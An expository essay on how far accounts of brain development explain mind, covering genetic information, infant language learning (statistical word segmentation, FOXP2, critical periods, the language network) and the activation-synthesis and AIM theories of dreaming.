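The genome could not hold a list of every neuron's connections. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes and about 86 billion neurons, or more than four million neurons for each gene. The DNA outside those genes matters as well, so a fairer comparison counts the whole genome in bits. DNA has four bases, so each base can carry at most two bits, as Maynard Smith explains. The roughly 3.1 billion bases of the human genome can therefore hold about 6.2 billion bits. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits. Naming just one target for every neuron would take about 3 trillion bits, some 500 times the genome's capacity, and a typical neuron has thousands of connections.

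This rules out a literal blueprint, but not a short set of rules that produces a complicated result. Maynard Smith once hoped to measure how much information an adult body contains by dividing an image of it into black and white dots and counting them. He gave up the method when he compared a random pattern with a black circle. The random pattern needs one bit for every dot. The circle needs only a rule, which is to colour a dot at (x, y) black if

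> (x − a)² + (y − b)² < r²

where (a, b) is the centre and r the radius. He concluded that the genome is a recipe and not a blueprint. It doesn't have to encode the physics and chemistry that turn the ingredients into a cake.

### Where is the programme?

A recipe still suggests that the instructions are in one place and the materials in another. Keller doubted this and suggested that we could equally see the cell as the programme and the DNA as data. *Biophysics and systems biology* similarly calls DNA a database and objects that much of the logic of living systems lies outside it. Defenders of the metaphor answer that every program needs a computer to run it. The paper replies that the programme is then spread over the computer and the tape, so it is no longer specifically genetic.

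The British biologist Conrad Waddington had already pictured development without instructions. In 1957 he drew a developing cell as a ball rolling down a hillside that divides into valleys, each leading to a different type of cell. Below the surface, ropes tied to pegs, which represent genes, pull the hillside into shape. Each peg pulls at several points, and several pegs pull at every point, so no single gene determines the shape of a valley. Waddington used the word canalisation for the tendency of development to reach the same result despite disturbances. If a valley has steep sides, a ball knocked off course rolls back to the bottom. Near a fork, where the ground is flatter, a small knock can send it into another valley. The picture is consistent with both the similarity of brains across a species and the differences between identical twins, though it does not predict which disturbances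 will matter.

Developmental systems theorists go further and deny that genes have a privileged role. The psychologist Susan Oyama argued in the 1980s that talk of genetic instructions revives preformation, the old belief that an egg contains a miniature adult, because it assumes the form is already in the DNA and so doesn't explain how it develops. The philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray added that organisms inherit much besides DNA. Griffiths (2001), in *Genetic Information*, mentions finches that lay their eggs in the nests of the species that reared them. Sometimes a female lays in another species' nest by mistake. If her chicks survive there, they and their descendants use the new host, without any change in their genes. Griffiths's general claim, which he calls the parity thesis, is that any defensible sense in which genes carry developmental information also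 applies to some other factors.

Critics accept that many factors are necessary but deny that they all contribute in the same way. Changing one letter of DNA can change one particular amino acid in one protein, but few temperature changes have such specific effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2024) reports that Griffiths himself, with Karola Stotz, has since rejected the strong versions of parity. Their later view allows nucleic acids a distinctive role as templates for proteins.

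Mitchell and Cheney try to keep that distinctive role without the blueprint. Their model is the autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle. The first half of the network compresses pictures, of horses for example, into a few numbers, and the second half, the decoder, expands these numbers into pictures again. Since a few numbers cannot hold every detail, the network has to capture what horses have in common, and some versions can then generate pictures of new horses. Mitchell and Cheney propose that evolution has done the compressing, the genome is the narrow middle, and the embryo does the expanding. Unlike the network, the embryo has to build its own decoder as it grows.

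The comparison helps explain how breeders can change one trait while leaving others alone, even though most traits depend on many genetic variants and most variants affect several traits. Some image generators also spread each feature over many internal variables, yet their users can make a face older without altering its expression, because a particular combination of variables controls age. The comparison is weaker for learning. Autoencoders learn by comparing their output with the original picture, whereas natural selection has no original and works only through which organisms reproduce. Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge this limit. Most of the evidence they cite was already familiar to biologists, so they still have to show that their proposal can predict something new.

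### Experience that everyone gets

Genes need not specify every detail of development when the environment reliably supplies the rest. If a kitten's eyelid stays shut for its first three months, most neurons in its visual cortex stop responding to that eye, and opening the eye later does not restore normal sight. Closing an adult cat's eye for as long does little harm. In the 1980s the psychologist William Greenough and his colleagues used "experience-expectant" to describe development that relies, as the kitten's does, on input that practically every member of the species gets at the right age. They contrasted it with "experience-dependent" development, in which the brain changes according to what an individual happens to encounter.

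Retinal waves may supply expected input early. Young fish and frogs, which develop outside the mother, can refine their visual wiring by looking at things. Mammals and birds develop in the dark of a womb or egg, and *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* speculates that the waves evolved to replace the patterns that vision would have provided.

The same process can be expectant in one respect and dependent in another. A newly hatched gosling follows the first moving thing it meets and treats it as a parent. Goslings almost always meet something suitable, but nothing they inherit determines which goose, or which person, it will be. Mayr called programmes that leave room for such learning "open". Similarly, nearly all toddlers grow up among people who use a language, and development can rely on that however much grammar is innate, but only some of them hear English.

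### Does the word already assume meaning?

"Information" does not have to involve meaning. In the mathematical theory that the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948, two variables carry information about each other if knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

> I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, measured in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Crocodile eggs, for example, develop as males at intermediate nest temperatures and as females at extreme ones. If half the nests fall in each range and temperature completely determines sex, we have one bit of uncertainty about an egg's sex before we know the temperature and none afterwards, so the temperature carries one bit of information about the sex. Information of this kind is symmetric, so the sex also carries one bit about the temperature. It is also found everywhere,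 in nests as well as in genes.

Biologists who speak of genetic instructions seem to mean more than this. Griffiths points out that human genes reliably lead to stunted limbs in the presence of the drug thalidomide. If "instruction" meant only a reliable connection, the genome would contain the instruction to grow stunted limbs on exposure to thalidomide. Instead, we say that the drug interfered with the instructions, which implies that they were for something and that development can fail to follow them.

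Maynard Smith defends this richer sense. We can predict rain from a dark cloud, but the cloud is not dark because it gives us that information, whereas a weather forecast has the form it does because of what it conveys. He thinks genes resemble the forecast, since natural selection preserved their sequences because of the proteins and bodies they helped to produce. To show that this requires no author, he imagines a programmer who wants a program for the board game Fox and Geese. The programmer starts with random strings of ones and zeros that set the geese's strategy, lets them play, and copies the winners with small random changes. The resulting string is as good as one written deliberately, and an observer could not tell which it was. Maynard Smith argues that if the written string contains instructions, so does the selected one. He doubts, though, that comparing development with a computer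 program has helped biologists much.

Griffiths replies that selection does not set genes apart, because it also shaped the finches' habit of choosing the host that reared them, and that habit can go wrong too. The genetic code, the correspondence between triplets of bases and the amino acids in a protein, does not depend on a history of selection either. The triplet CCC specifies the amino acid proline even in a useless stretch of DNA, or when a biotechnologist has inserted it in the mistaken belief that it specifies something else. Griffiths thinks that, apart from the code, talk of information in biology is a way of talking about correlation, much as we might say that the planets compute their orbits.

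Another argument weighs heavily against using Maynard Smith's sense of "information" to explain development. Suppose that two embryos have the same version of a gene, but one inherited it from a long line of ancestors and in the other it arose by a new mutation. Only the inherited one has a history of selection, but both affect the embryo in the same way, so an explanation of how the embryo develops can leave the history out. The history does help to explain why so many members of the species have this version of the gene, and Maynard Smith's sense of "information" may be useful for that.

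Developmental explanations don't need meaning, although their vocabulary suggests they do. We can replace "the gene instructs these cells to make an eye" with an account of which protein attaches to which stretch of DNA and what the cells then do. Feller's claim that retinal waves "instruct" the wiring can also be read causally, as saying that the wiring depends on the pattern of the waves and not just on their presence. *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information in development and evolution* (Griffiths, 2017) treats information as a measure of how precisely a cause determines its effect. Mitchell and Cheney's "model of the organism" could similarly mean a compact set of constraints on growth.

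Some philosophers hope to explain the content of thoughts in terms of biological functions, as Maynard Smith does for the content of genes. But even if genes do have content, it is about proteins or eyes. The gene variants that help a child learn to speak are not about what the child's words refer to, such as milk.

### A species and one child

The family dog has heard "more" at the same meals as the toddler but will never say it. A developmental account can explain this difference by the brains they inherited and grew. With canalisation, it can also explain why children in very different households nearly all come to speak. It may also explain some differences between children, such as why one starts talking later than another, when their genes or early growth differ in a relevant way.

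The developmental programme does not explain why the girl says "more" and not *encore*, which depends on the language her family speaks. Similarly, nothing the student shares with other people explains why she dreamed of a train on Monday, even if REM sleep runs through an inherited programme of its own, as one theory proposes.

Someone could object that development continues after birth, so a complete account of it would include every meal at which the girl had heard the word and every station where the student had waited. Such an account might well explain the word and the dream, but only because it included particular events in one person's life, most of which no other member of the species has shared.

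## Language development: what the brain account explains

Nearly every child learns to talk, on roughly the same timetable, and most adults process language mainly in the left side of the brain. An account of how the brain develops should explain these regularities. Much of the evidence comes from experiments using speech that means nothing to the listener, so it also gives some idea of how much such an account can explain without mentioning what words mean.

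### Finding the words

Babies start to learn about speech before they are born. *Narrowing Perceptual Sensitivity to the Native Language in Infancy* reports that newborns can tell their own language from languages of other families, and prefer their mother's voice and the stories she read aloud during pregnancy. At six months they can distinguish speech sounds from many languages. By 10 to 12 months this ability has narrowed to the distinctions that matter in their own language.

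Babies also have to find out where words begin and end, since speakers rarely pause between them. One clue is the transitional probability from one syllable to the next:

> P(Y|X) = frequency of XY ÷ frequency of X

In "pretty baby", "ty" follows "pre" much more reliably than "ba" follows "ty", because people put many other words after "pretty".

Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested whether infants use this clue in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (1996). They played 24 infants two minutes of synthetic speech made of four nonsense words, such as *bidaku* and *padoti*, in random order. The speech was monotone and had no pauses, so it sounded something like *bidakupadotigolabu*. Within a word, each syllable predicted the next with a probability of 1. At the end of a word the probability fell to a third, because any of the other three words could follow. Afterwards,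 the infants heard one item at a time, for as long as they kept looking at a flashing light. They listened to the words for about 8.0 seconds on average, and to the same syllables in a new order for about 8.9 seconds, presumably because the new order was less familiar.

A second experiment, with another 24 infants, used a harder comparison. It tested words against "part-words", which joined the end of one word to the beginning of another, so the infants had heard these sequences too. They still listened longer to the part-words, for 7.6 seconds against 6.8 for the words. But the two minutes of speech contained each word about 45 times and each part-word only about 15 times, so the infants might just have noticed which sequences were common. The same researchers later matched the frequencies, and infants could still tell words from part-words.

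In *Statistical language learning in neonates revealed by event-related brain potentials*, Teinonen, Fellman and colleagues (2009) recorded electrical responses from the brains of sleeping newborns and found that even they detected word boundaries in a stream of syllables. A later study, *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech but only retain the first syllable of words*, suggests that newborns keep only part of what they detect.

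*Bidaku* has no meaning, so we can fully explain how infants pick it out without mentioning content. But the ability isn't specific to language or to humans. According to the newborn study, primates, rodents and dogs also learn statistical patterns like these in sound. A family dog may well be able to pick the word "more" out of mealtime talk, so this skill can't be what separates the dog from a toddler.

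### A live speaker

By nine months, babies who hear only English are losing the ability to distinguish some Mandarin consonants. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tried to reverse the loss. Native Mandarin speakers read to American nine-month-olds and played with them in twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. A control group had the same sessions in English. The researchers then trained the infants to turn their heads when a repeated sound changed, and tested them on two Mandarin consonants that English speakers find hard to tell apart. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. After five hours of Mandarin, the American infants did about as well as infants who had grown up hearing it in Taiwan.

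In a second experiment, one group of infants watched recordings of the same speakers and materials, and another group only heard them. Neither group did better than the infants who had heard no Mandarin, although both had heard more of it than the infants in the live sessions, about 50,000 syllables compared with 33,000.

The samples were small, with 10 infants completing the live Mandarin sessions and the test, and 28 completing the recorded ones. The recordings also held the infants' attention less well. On a five-point scale, observers rated attention at 3.5 for the live speakers, 2.8 for the video and 1.5 for the sound alone. Attention probably isn't the whole explanation, since the infants who watched the video were more attentive than those who only listened but learned no more. Some learning of this kind also doesn't require a live person. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for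 voice perception* cites studies in which infants regained their sensitivity to faces of another race from videos, and to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a live person motivates infants and holds their attention. They also point out that the speakers often looked at the toy or picture they were talking about, and that the infants followed their gaze. This may have helped the infants pick out the word for the toy and the sounds in it. Only the second suggestion assumes that the speaker's words have meaning. Someone could be more interesting than a television while talking nonsense, but following a speaker's gaze to the thing she is naming helps only if her word names something.

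### One family and one gene

About half the members of a large London family, known as the KE family, have serious trouble speaking. The difficulty runs through three generations in the pattern expected from a change in a single gene. In 2001 Cecilia Lai, Simon Fisher and colleagues found the change in FOXP2, a gene whose protein attaches to DNA and regulates other genes. Affected members have one altered amino acid in the part of the protein that attaches to DNA. The same team found that an unrelated boy with similar difficulties had a chromosome break that disrupted the same gene, so something else in the family's genes or upbringing is unlikely to be the cause.

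The linguist Myrna Gopnik reported in 1990 that affected members had trouble with grammatical features such as tense and number, and journalists were soon writing about a "grammar gene". But Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues later found much wider difficulties. Affected members struggled to make sequences of mouth and face movements, even when they weren't speaking, and on average they scored lower than their relatives on non-verbal tests. Other animals have versions of the gene. When researchers reduced its activity in a brain area that young zebra finches use to learn songs, the birds copied their tutors less accurately.

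The FOXP2 mutation explains well why one KE sibling struggles to speak and another doesn't, but it explains much less about how humans are able to speak. A gene can be necessary for an ability without containing the plan for it. FOXP2 influences circuits that many other genes and practice also shape, much as the eye gene in mice and flies starts a process that the surrounding cells can carry out. A child with the mutation may know that she wants more milk and still be unable to say the word.

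### Age and grammar

People who start a language in childhood usually end up speaking it better than people who start as adults. Researchers call the favourable years a critical or sensitive period, but it is hard to tell when they end. If the ability to learn grammar collapsed at 15 and mastering a language took ten years, someone who began at six would have only nine good years and would fall slightly short. We might then wrongly conclude that the ability starts to fail at six.

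Separating the effects of a learner's present age, starting age and years of practice requires a very large sample. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, collected one with an online grammar quiz that guessed people's native language and dialect of English from their answers. Users shared it more than 300,000 times on Facebook, and the researchers analysed results from 669,498 people. They fitted a model in which people learn at a constant rate up to some age and more slowly afterwards, and estimated that age from the data. The best fit was 17.4 years, much later than most researchers had supposed. Because grammar takes so long to master, learners still had to start by age 10 to 12 to end up close to native speakers.

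*More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects* (Chen and Hartshorne, 2021) added new participants, a more flexible model and a better measure of grammatical knowledge, and put the decline between 17.9 and 18.3 years of age. But *Critical Period Claim Revisited* (2022) reanalysed the original data and rejected a single age for everyone. For monolinguals, bilinguals and people immersed in English early, a model without a sudden change fitted better.

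Even a sharp drop at 17 or 18 would not have to come from brain maturation. Many people leave school at about that age and have less time to study, and the study did not randomly assign the age at which participants began English. Hartshorne and colleagues use "critical period" for the pattern, whatever causes it. Mayberry and Kluender (2017), in *Rethinking the critical period for language*, argue that we should separate the effects of starting a first language late, as some deaf people do with sign language, from those of starting a second language late. Someone who learns English as a second language at twenty can build on the first.

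### The language network grows up

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows which parts of the brain are more active by tracking changes in blood oxygen. In adults, language activates a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left. Damage there often leaves an adult with lasting difficulty speaking or understanding, but a child with similar damage often develops language in the right hemisphere. One explanation was that both hemispheres process language in young children and the left gradually takes over.

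Ozernov-Palchik, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization*, tested this on 273 children aged 4 to 16 and 107 adults. They listened to stories and to similar sounds they could not understand, and the researchers located each person's language areas separately. By age four, the network was as strongly left-sided as in adults. As children got older, it responded more strongly to language and its regions became better co-ordinated. The right hemisphere can therefore take over even when the left is already dominant, at least from age four. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the researchers still need to find out which areas process language in younger children.

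Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain*, studied some of these younger children at a hospital in Paris. Surgeons there had implanted electrodes in the brains of 46 people with severe epilepsy, aged 2 to 46, to find the source of their seizures. The researchers recorded activity at more than 7,400 sites while the patients listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. They then checked whether they could predict the activity from features of the speech, and vice versa.

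The researchers found brain signals for features of speech sounds, such as whether a consonant was nasal, as clearly in children aged two to five as in older people. These signals peaked about 150 milliseconds after a sound began and faded quickly. Word-level signals peaked at about 350 milliseconds, lasted up to two seconds, and were weaker in the youngest group. In several regions beyond the main speech areas, the researchers detected no language features in these children.

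This does not quite match the fMRI results, which show frontal language areas responding to stories in children aged four to six. The two studies could both be right, because a region can become more active for stories before anyone can read particular features of words from its activity, and the Paris group also included younger children. But the small number of patients, their epilepsy and the chance placement of electrodes could also have hidden features that were there. Even in the region that responded most, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity was only 0.05 for the youngest children and 0.13 for those aged 6 to 11, where 1 would be perfect.

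The study's word-level features were word frequency and part of speech. The study could therefore show that a child's brain distinguishes a frequent noun from a rare verb without showing that it distinguishes a fox from a rose. Brain activity carries information about these features in Shannon's sense, but showing that the activity is about foxes requires a further argument.

### Grammar without meaning

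The American linguist Noam Chomsky gave the best-known reason for thinking that a science of language can put meaning aside. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957) he compared two strings of words:

> Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
>
> Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless." Both are nonsense, and he assumed that nobody had ever said either, yet any speaker of English can tell that only the first is grammatical. He concluded that being grammatical is different from being meaningful and from being statistically likely. On this view, called the autonomy of syntax, linguists can describe the rules for combining words without mentioning what the words mean.

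Chomsky also held that children inherit much of their capacity for grammar, because what they hear is too limited to teach it. We turn "The boy is happy" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child might guess that the rule is to move the first "is". But that rule would turn "The boy who is watching Mickey is happy" into "Is the boy who watching Mickey is happy?" The right rule moves the "is" of the main clause, and Chomsky thought that children rarely hear sentences that would teach them the difference. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted thirty children aged three to five to ask such questions. None of the children made this mistake, though they made many others.

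The statistical half of Chomsky's argument has held up poorly. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it assigned "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" a probability about 200,000 times higher than that of the same words in reverse order. The training text did not contain the sentence, but the model had grouped words that are used in similar ways, so it could estimate the probability of new combinations.

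Chomsky's sentence still shows that we can recognise grammatical form in a sentence that makes no sense. But it doesn't show how children learn that form, because the adults who judge the sentence have spent years hearing sentences that do make sense. Similarly, a chess player can recognise a legal move that serves no purpose, but may have learned the rules in games that people were trying to win.

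### Learning what speakers intend

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks that children use meaning to learn grammar. In his usage-based theory, set out in *Constructing a Language* (2003), they do this with two general skills, working out what other people are trying to direct their attention to and finding patterns in what people say. A child who hears "more milk" and "more toast" in situations she understands learns the frame "more" plus whatever she wants again. On his account, she later generalises from many such frames to broader patterns, without needing an inherited grammar.

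Nameera Akhtar tested one prediction of this theory in 1999 by teaching children new verbs in an order that English does not use, as in "Elmo the car gopping". Four-year-olds usually corrected the order when they used the verb themselves, but two- and three-year-olds often copied it. This suggests that the younger children had not yet formed a general rule about where verbs go. Yet children may understand more than they can produce. In 2006 Yael Gertner, Cynthia Fisher and Julie Eisengart showed 21-month-olds two videos while a voice said something like "The duck is gorping the bunny". The children looked longer at the video of the duck acting on the bunny, although they had never heard the verb. So they had some general knowledge of word order before two, earlier than Tomasello's theory predicts, though the result doesn't prove that they inherited this knowledge.

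Tomasello also argues that a child forming a question has no reason to pull a word out of the middle of "the boy who is watching Mickey" if she understands that the whole phrase refers to one boy. If this is right, knowing what a phrase refers to explains some of what Chomsky attributed to inherited grammar. Linguists could then write down the rules of English without mentioning meaning, but they could not explain how children learn them without it. Hartshorne and colleagues had a small version of this difficulty in their quiz. They could test much of grammar by asking whether a sentence was acceptable, but for some rules they had to ask which picture it described.

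### Shallow and deep understanding

Recent work on the adult brain gives some support to each side. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the brain's language network, which it calls the core language system, understands language only shallowly. The network recognises words, works out how they fit together and produces an approximate meaning based on how people use words together. To understand a sentence deeply, the brain has to pass this result to areas outside the network that build models of people, objects and places, or that hold memories and knowledge of the world.

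Two main findings suggest that the language network's own work is limited. The network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about someone walking her dog in the park, and people with severe damage to it can still reason and make sense of the world. The best evidence that information passes from this network to other brain regions comes from stories about what characters believe. These stories activate a region above and behind the right ear that also responds to silent films about people's thoughts. The evidence is thinner for physical events and places, and some studies of other areas have found no sign of such a transfer.

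The equal response to the nonsense sentence does not show that the underlying neural activity was the same, because an fMRI signal adds up the activity of a great many neurons, and two sentences can produce equally strong signals from quite different patterns of activity. The researchers also acknowledge that activity outside the network does not guarantee deep understanding, since someone can try to picture a badly described room and fail. They add that there is no agreed behavioural test of how deeply a person has understood.

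If this proposal is right, Chomsky's separation of form from sense has something like a counterpart in the brain, where one system handles sentences whether or not they are plausible. But that system also responds to words and parts of words, and shows no sharp division between vocabulary and grammar, which fits Tomasello's theory better. Neither result settles how children learn. The proposal suggests that the toddler's "more" involves much more of her brain than the areas that recognise the word, because she also has to connect it with the cup, the milk and her father.

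Language models, the AI systems that learn by predicting text, have become evidence in this argument because they learn a great deal of grammar without inherited rules of English and without objects or parents to learn from. Casto and colleagues treat early ones, such as GPT-2, as examples of what shallow understanding alone can achieve. Evanson and colleagues compared their patients' brain activity with the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after the model was trained. Training made the model's activity a better match for the brain at every age, and the improvement was larger for people over five than for younger children. They take this as a sign that brains and models share some principles of learning. But Llama trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while children need only a few million words. A defender of inherited grammar can say that the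 inheritance makes up for this gap, and a usage-based theorist can say that children need less because they know what people are talking about. The models show that text contains enough information to learn much of grammar, but not that children learn it that way.

### What "more" requires

A scientist could describe much of the toddler's learning without saying what "more" means. She could explain how the girl learned to distinguish the word's sounds, pick it out of the stream of speech, and move her lips and tongue to produce it. She could also explain why the word was English and why the girl tends to put it before "milk" rather than after. All of this might also be true of a child who didn't know what the word was for.

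The next step would be to link the word "more" to the situations in which the girl hears and says it, such as an empty cup, the last biscuit, the end of a song and a swing coming to rest. In each, something she enjoyed has stopped and could happen again, which is very nearly what "more" means when she says it. The situations have no shape, colour or sound in common. A neuroscientist might one day find a brain state that occurs in all of them and describe the link in those terms, but only after grouping the situations by what the word is about.

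Kuhl's experiments are easy to describe without referring to meaning. The researchers varied whether the speaker was present and measured whether infants turned their heads when a sound changed. Experiments on word learning are harder to describe this way. In 1994 Tomasello and Michelle Barton had an adult tell two-year-olds, "Let's find the toma." She took an unfamiliar object out of a container, frowned and put it back, and did the same with others until she found one that pleased her. The children generally took "toma" to be the name of the object that pleased her, not the first one they saw after hearing the word.

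To describe these findings without mentioning meaning, we would need a separate rule for each cue. For this result, the rule would be that children attach a word to whatever comes just before a smile. In other experiments, children rely on where the speaker is looking, or on whether she says "There!" or "Whoops!" after an action. It is simpler to say that children use whatever shows what the speaker is talking about, which also predicts that they will use cues nobody has tested yet.

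In one experiment, two-year-olds applied a new name to the one toy that the speaker had not seen before, as if they were taking account of what was new to her. Larissa Samuelson and Linda Smith objected that ordinary attention and memory might be enough to explain this. In 1998 they got a similar result just by having children play with one toy in a different place, which made it stand out. Gil Diesendruck and colleagues replied in 2004 with an experiment in which the toy moved to the new place by accident, and the children no longer favoured it. The two sides disagree about how children find out what a speaker means, but they agree that children do find out which toy the name belongs to, and both need this fact to say what they are explaining.

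The same goes for studies of learning from screens. *Let's Chat*, which compares speakers on video with speakers in the room, describes the child's task as "recognizing referential intent". *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes a study in which an adult said "I'm meeping this toy" while turning it, and children had to find "meeping" in one of two film clips. A researcher can count a look at the turning clip as correct only because she has decided that "meeping" names the turning. Her decision settles what the word means in the experiment, but explaining what makes it mean that for the child is a matter for theories of what fixes reference.

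A girl who says "more" at the table may have learned the adult word, or only a way of getting milk. Nobody decided in advance what the word would mean to her. To find out, we could watch what she says when a swing stops, or when she sees a full jug before she has had any milk. But we would not know which situations to test without some idea of what the word might mean.

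## Dreaming: what the brain account explains

To judge whether a child has learned a new word, researchers have to know what the word means. The best-known brain theory of dreaming began by setting aside the question of what dreams are about. In the 1970s two Harvard psychiatrists, Allan Hobson and Robert McCarley, tried to explain the form of dreams, meaning the features that dreams tend to share whatever their content. Sleepers see vivid scenes with their eyes shut, places and people change without warning, and the dreamer rarely notices that anything is odd. The student's dream had this form, while the train, the platform and the bag were part of its content.

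### Signals from the brainstem

Hobson and McCarley (1977), in *The brain as a dream state generator*, called their theory the activation-synthesis hypothesis, after its two stages. Activation begins in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. During REM sleep, brainstem cells that help move the eyes and keep the body balanced fire in intense, irregular bursts and excite the forebrain, which includes the cortex. In the synthesis stage, the forebrain compares these signals with stored memories and combines them into a dream. The cycle is automatic, so it starts whether or not the sleeper has anything on her mind.

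Much of the evidence came from cats. During a cat's REM sleep, large electrical waves appear in the brainstem, in a relay station for vision and in the visual cortex. *Waking and dreaming consciousness* (Hobson and Friston, 2012) describes recordings that connect these waves with eye movements. When the eyes moved right, the wave was twice as large in the right relay station as in the left, and certain brainstem cells fired before the eyes moved. So the visual system receives a signal about the direction of each movement in advance. In waking life, such a signal would help the brain tell its own eye movements from movement in the world. In REM sleep there is nothing to see, yet the cells that send the signal are about six times more excitable.

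The student's dream might have worked in a similar way. If signals that normally go with running reached her forebrain while she lay still, she might have dreamed of running, and her memories would have supplied the setting.

Brain scans suggest that something like this happens in people. Hong (2025), in *Rapid Eye Movements in Sleep Furnish a Unique Probe*, reports that activity in the visual cortex of 24 sleepers peaked in time with their eye movements. He concludes that the eyes scan a dream scene as they would a room, and that the movements also help to generate the scene. But the timing also fits a simpler account, in which a brainstem signal moves the eyes and excites the visual cortex at the same time, without the eyes scanning anything.

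### Activation, input and modulation

Hobson later developed the hypothesis into the AIM model. In *Dreaming and the Brain*, Hobson, Pace-Schott and Stickgold (2000) set out the model in detail, describing the brain's state at any moment as a point in a three-dimensional space.

| | What it measures | Waking | Deep non-REM sleep | REM sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation (A) | How active the brain is | High | Low | High |
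| Input (I) | Where its signals come from | Outside | Little from either source | Inside |
| Modulation (M) | Ratio of noradrenaline and serotonin to acetylcholine | High | Intermediate | Very low |

The chemicals in the last row change how large parts of the brain respond to other signals. In animals, the cells that release noradrenaline and serotonin fire two to four times a second during waking, but only once every ten to a hundred seconds during REM sleep.

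Each dimension accounts for part of the form of dreams. High activation lets the dreamer draw on much stored information, which makes dreams rich. Because the input is internal, she seems to see and move while her eyes are shut and her muscles are slack. Hobson and his co-authors attribute poor memory and weak self-reflection mainly to low modulation. They think it also makes the brain's circuits less reliable, so that scenes shift strangely and the dreamer accepts them. They doubt that internal input alone explains dreams, because daydreams also have internal input but are fainter and less bizarre.

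Scans of sleeping people fit the model fairly well. *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming* (Hobson, Hong and Friston, 2014) cites studies in which the amygdala, a structure important for emotion, was more active in REM sleep than in waking, while a part of the frontal cortex that supports planning and self-monitoring showed little activity.

However, only some of dreamers' thinking fails. Kahn (2013), in *Brain basis of self*, distinguishes thinking within a dream, which works more or less normally, from thinking about the dream, which hardly happens. The student may reason that she will miss the train if she stops to close her bag, but she doesn't ask how she got to the station. A general chemical deficit would presumably impair both kinds of thinking. Hobson and Friston face a similar puzzle about why such odd events rarely startle dreamers. They suggest that dream scenes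 may consist of the brain's own predictions, so that nothing contradicts them, or that dreamers may remember too little to notice a change. They leave open which explanation is right.

The chemical part of the model also had the weakest evidence in people. In 2000 researchers could measure modulation directly almost only in animals, so for humans they relied mainly on drugs, such as those that promote REM sleep and dreaming by boosting acetylcholine. Hobson and his co-authors conceded that three dimensions could not capture the differences between emotional states, and they did not claim to explain the full variety of human experience.

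### Why infants have so much REM sleep

Newborns sleep for up to 16 hours a day and spend about half of that time in REM sleep, while adults get only about an hour and a half of REM sleep a day. In 1966 Howard Roffwarg, Joseph Muzio and William Dement proposed that REM sleep stimulates the developing brain at an age when the outside world provides little stimulation. Blumberg (2024), in *Ontogeny of Sleep*, notes that their famous chart of sleep across the lifespan combined their own data with those of other teams. Hobson later extended the curve to before birth. Hong, Fallon and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid Eye Movements in Sleep Furnish a Unique Probe Into Consciousness*, report that he extrapolated this part from a few premature newborns, but that ultrasound recordings of eye movements also suggest that REM sleep begins by about 23 weeks of pregnancy and takes up most of the third trimester.

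The French neurophysiologist Michel Jouvet proposed, more specifically, that REM sleep rehearses inherited behaviour. He had found that after damage to a small area of the brainstem, a cat's muscles no longer went slack in REM sleep, and the sleeping cat got up and stalked prey that wasn't there. In *Paradoxical sleep* (Jouvet, 1991), whose title is his name for REM sleep, he extended the idea to personality. Identical twins who grow up apart can resemble each other psychologically all their lives, even though experience keeps altering their brains. Jouvet argued that a single round of genetic programming in early life could not preserve such traits, so REM sleep must keep repeating it.

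Jouvet's theory is not needed to explain the twins, because experience may leave many inherited features of the brain alone. Antidepressants also provide evidence against it. Some suppress REM sleep for long periods, and Hobson and Friston remark on the surprising lack of any functional deficit. If REM sleep maintained people's characters, we would expect these patients to change. Hobson and Friston suggest that the drugs may substitute for REM sleep by boosting the chemicals whose cells normally rest during it. This might save their own theory, but it does not help Jouvet's, since extra serotonin carries no information about a person's inherited character.

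Mark Blumberg, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, studies the small twitches that babies make in their sleep. In the experiment in *Gating of reafference in the external cuneate nucleus during self-generated movements* (2016), researchers recorded from the brains of rats eight to ten days old while their limbs hung freely. About a tenth of a second after a forelimb twitched, there was a burst of activity in the area of cortex that handles sensation and movement. When the rats moved while awake, there was almost no activity there. These results suggest that twitches are not useless by-products of dreaming, which is how researchers long regarded them, according to *The Case of the Disappearing Spindle Burst*.

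According to *Sleep as a driver of pre- and postnatal brain development*, a cluster of brainstem cells sends a signal through the spinal cord, the limb twitches, and sensations from the limb return to the brain through a relay. The 2016 experiment found that this relay blocks sensations from the rat's own movements when the rat is awake but not when it is asleep. A twitch might help the brain link a muscle with the feeling of its movement, much as retinal waves help link the eyes with their targets.

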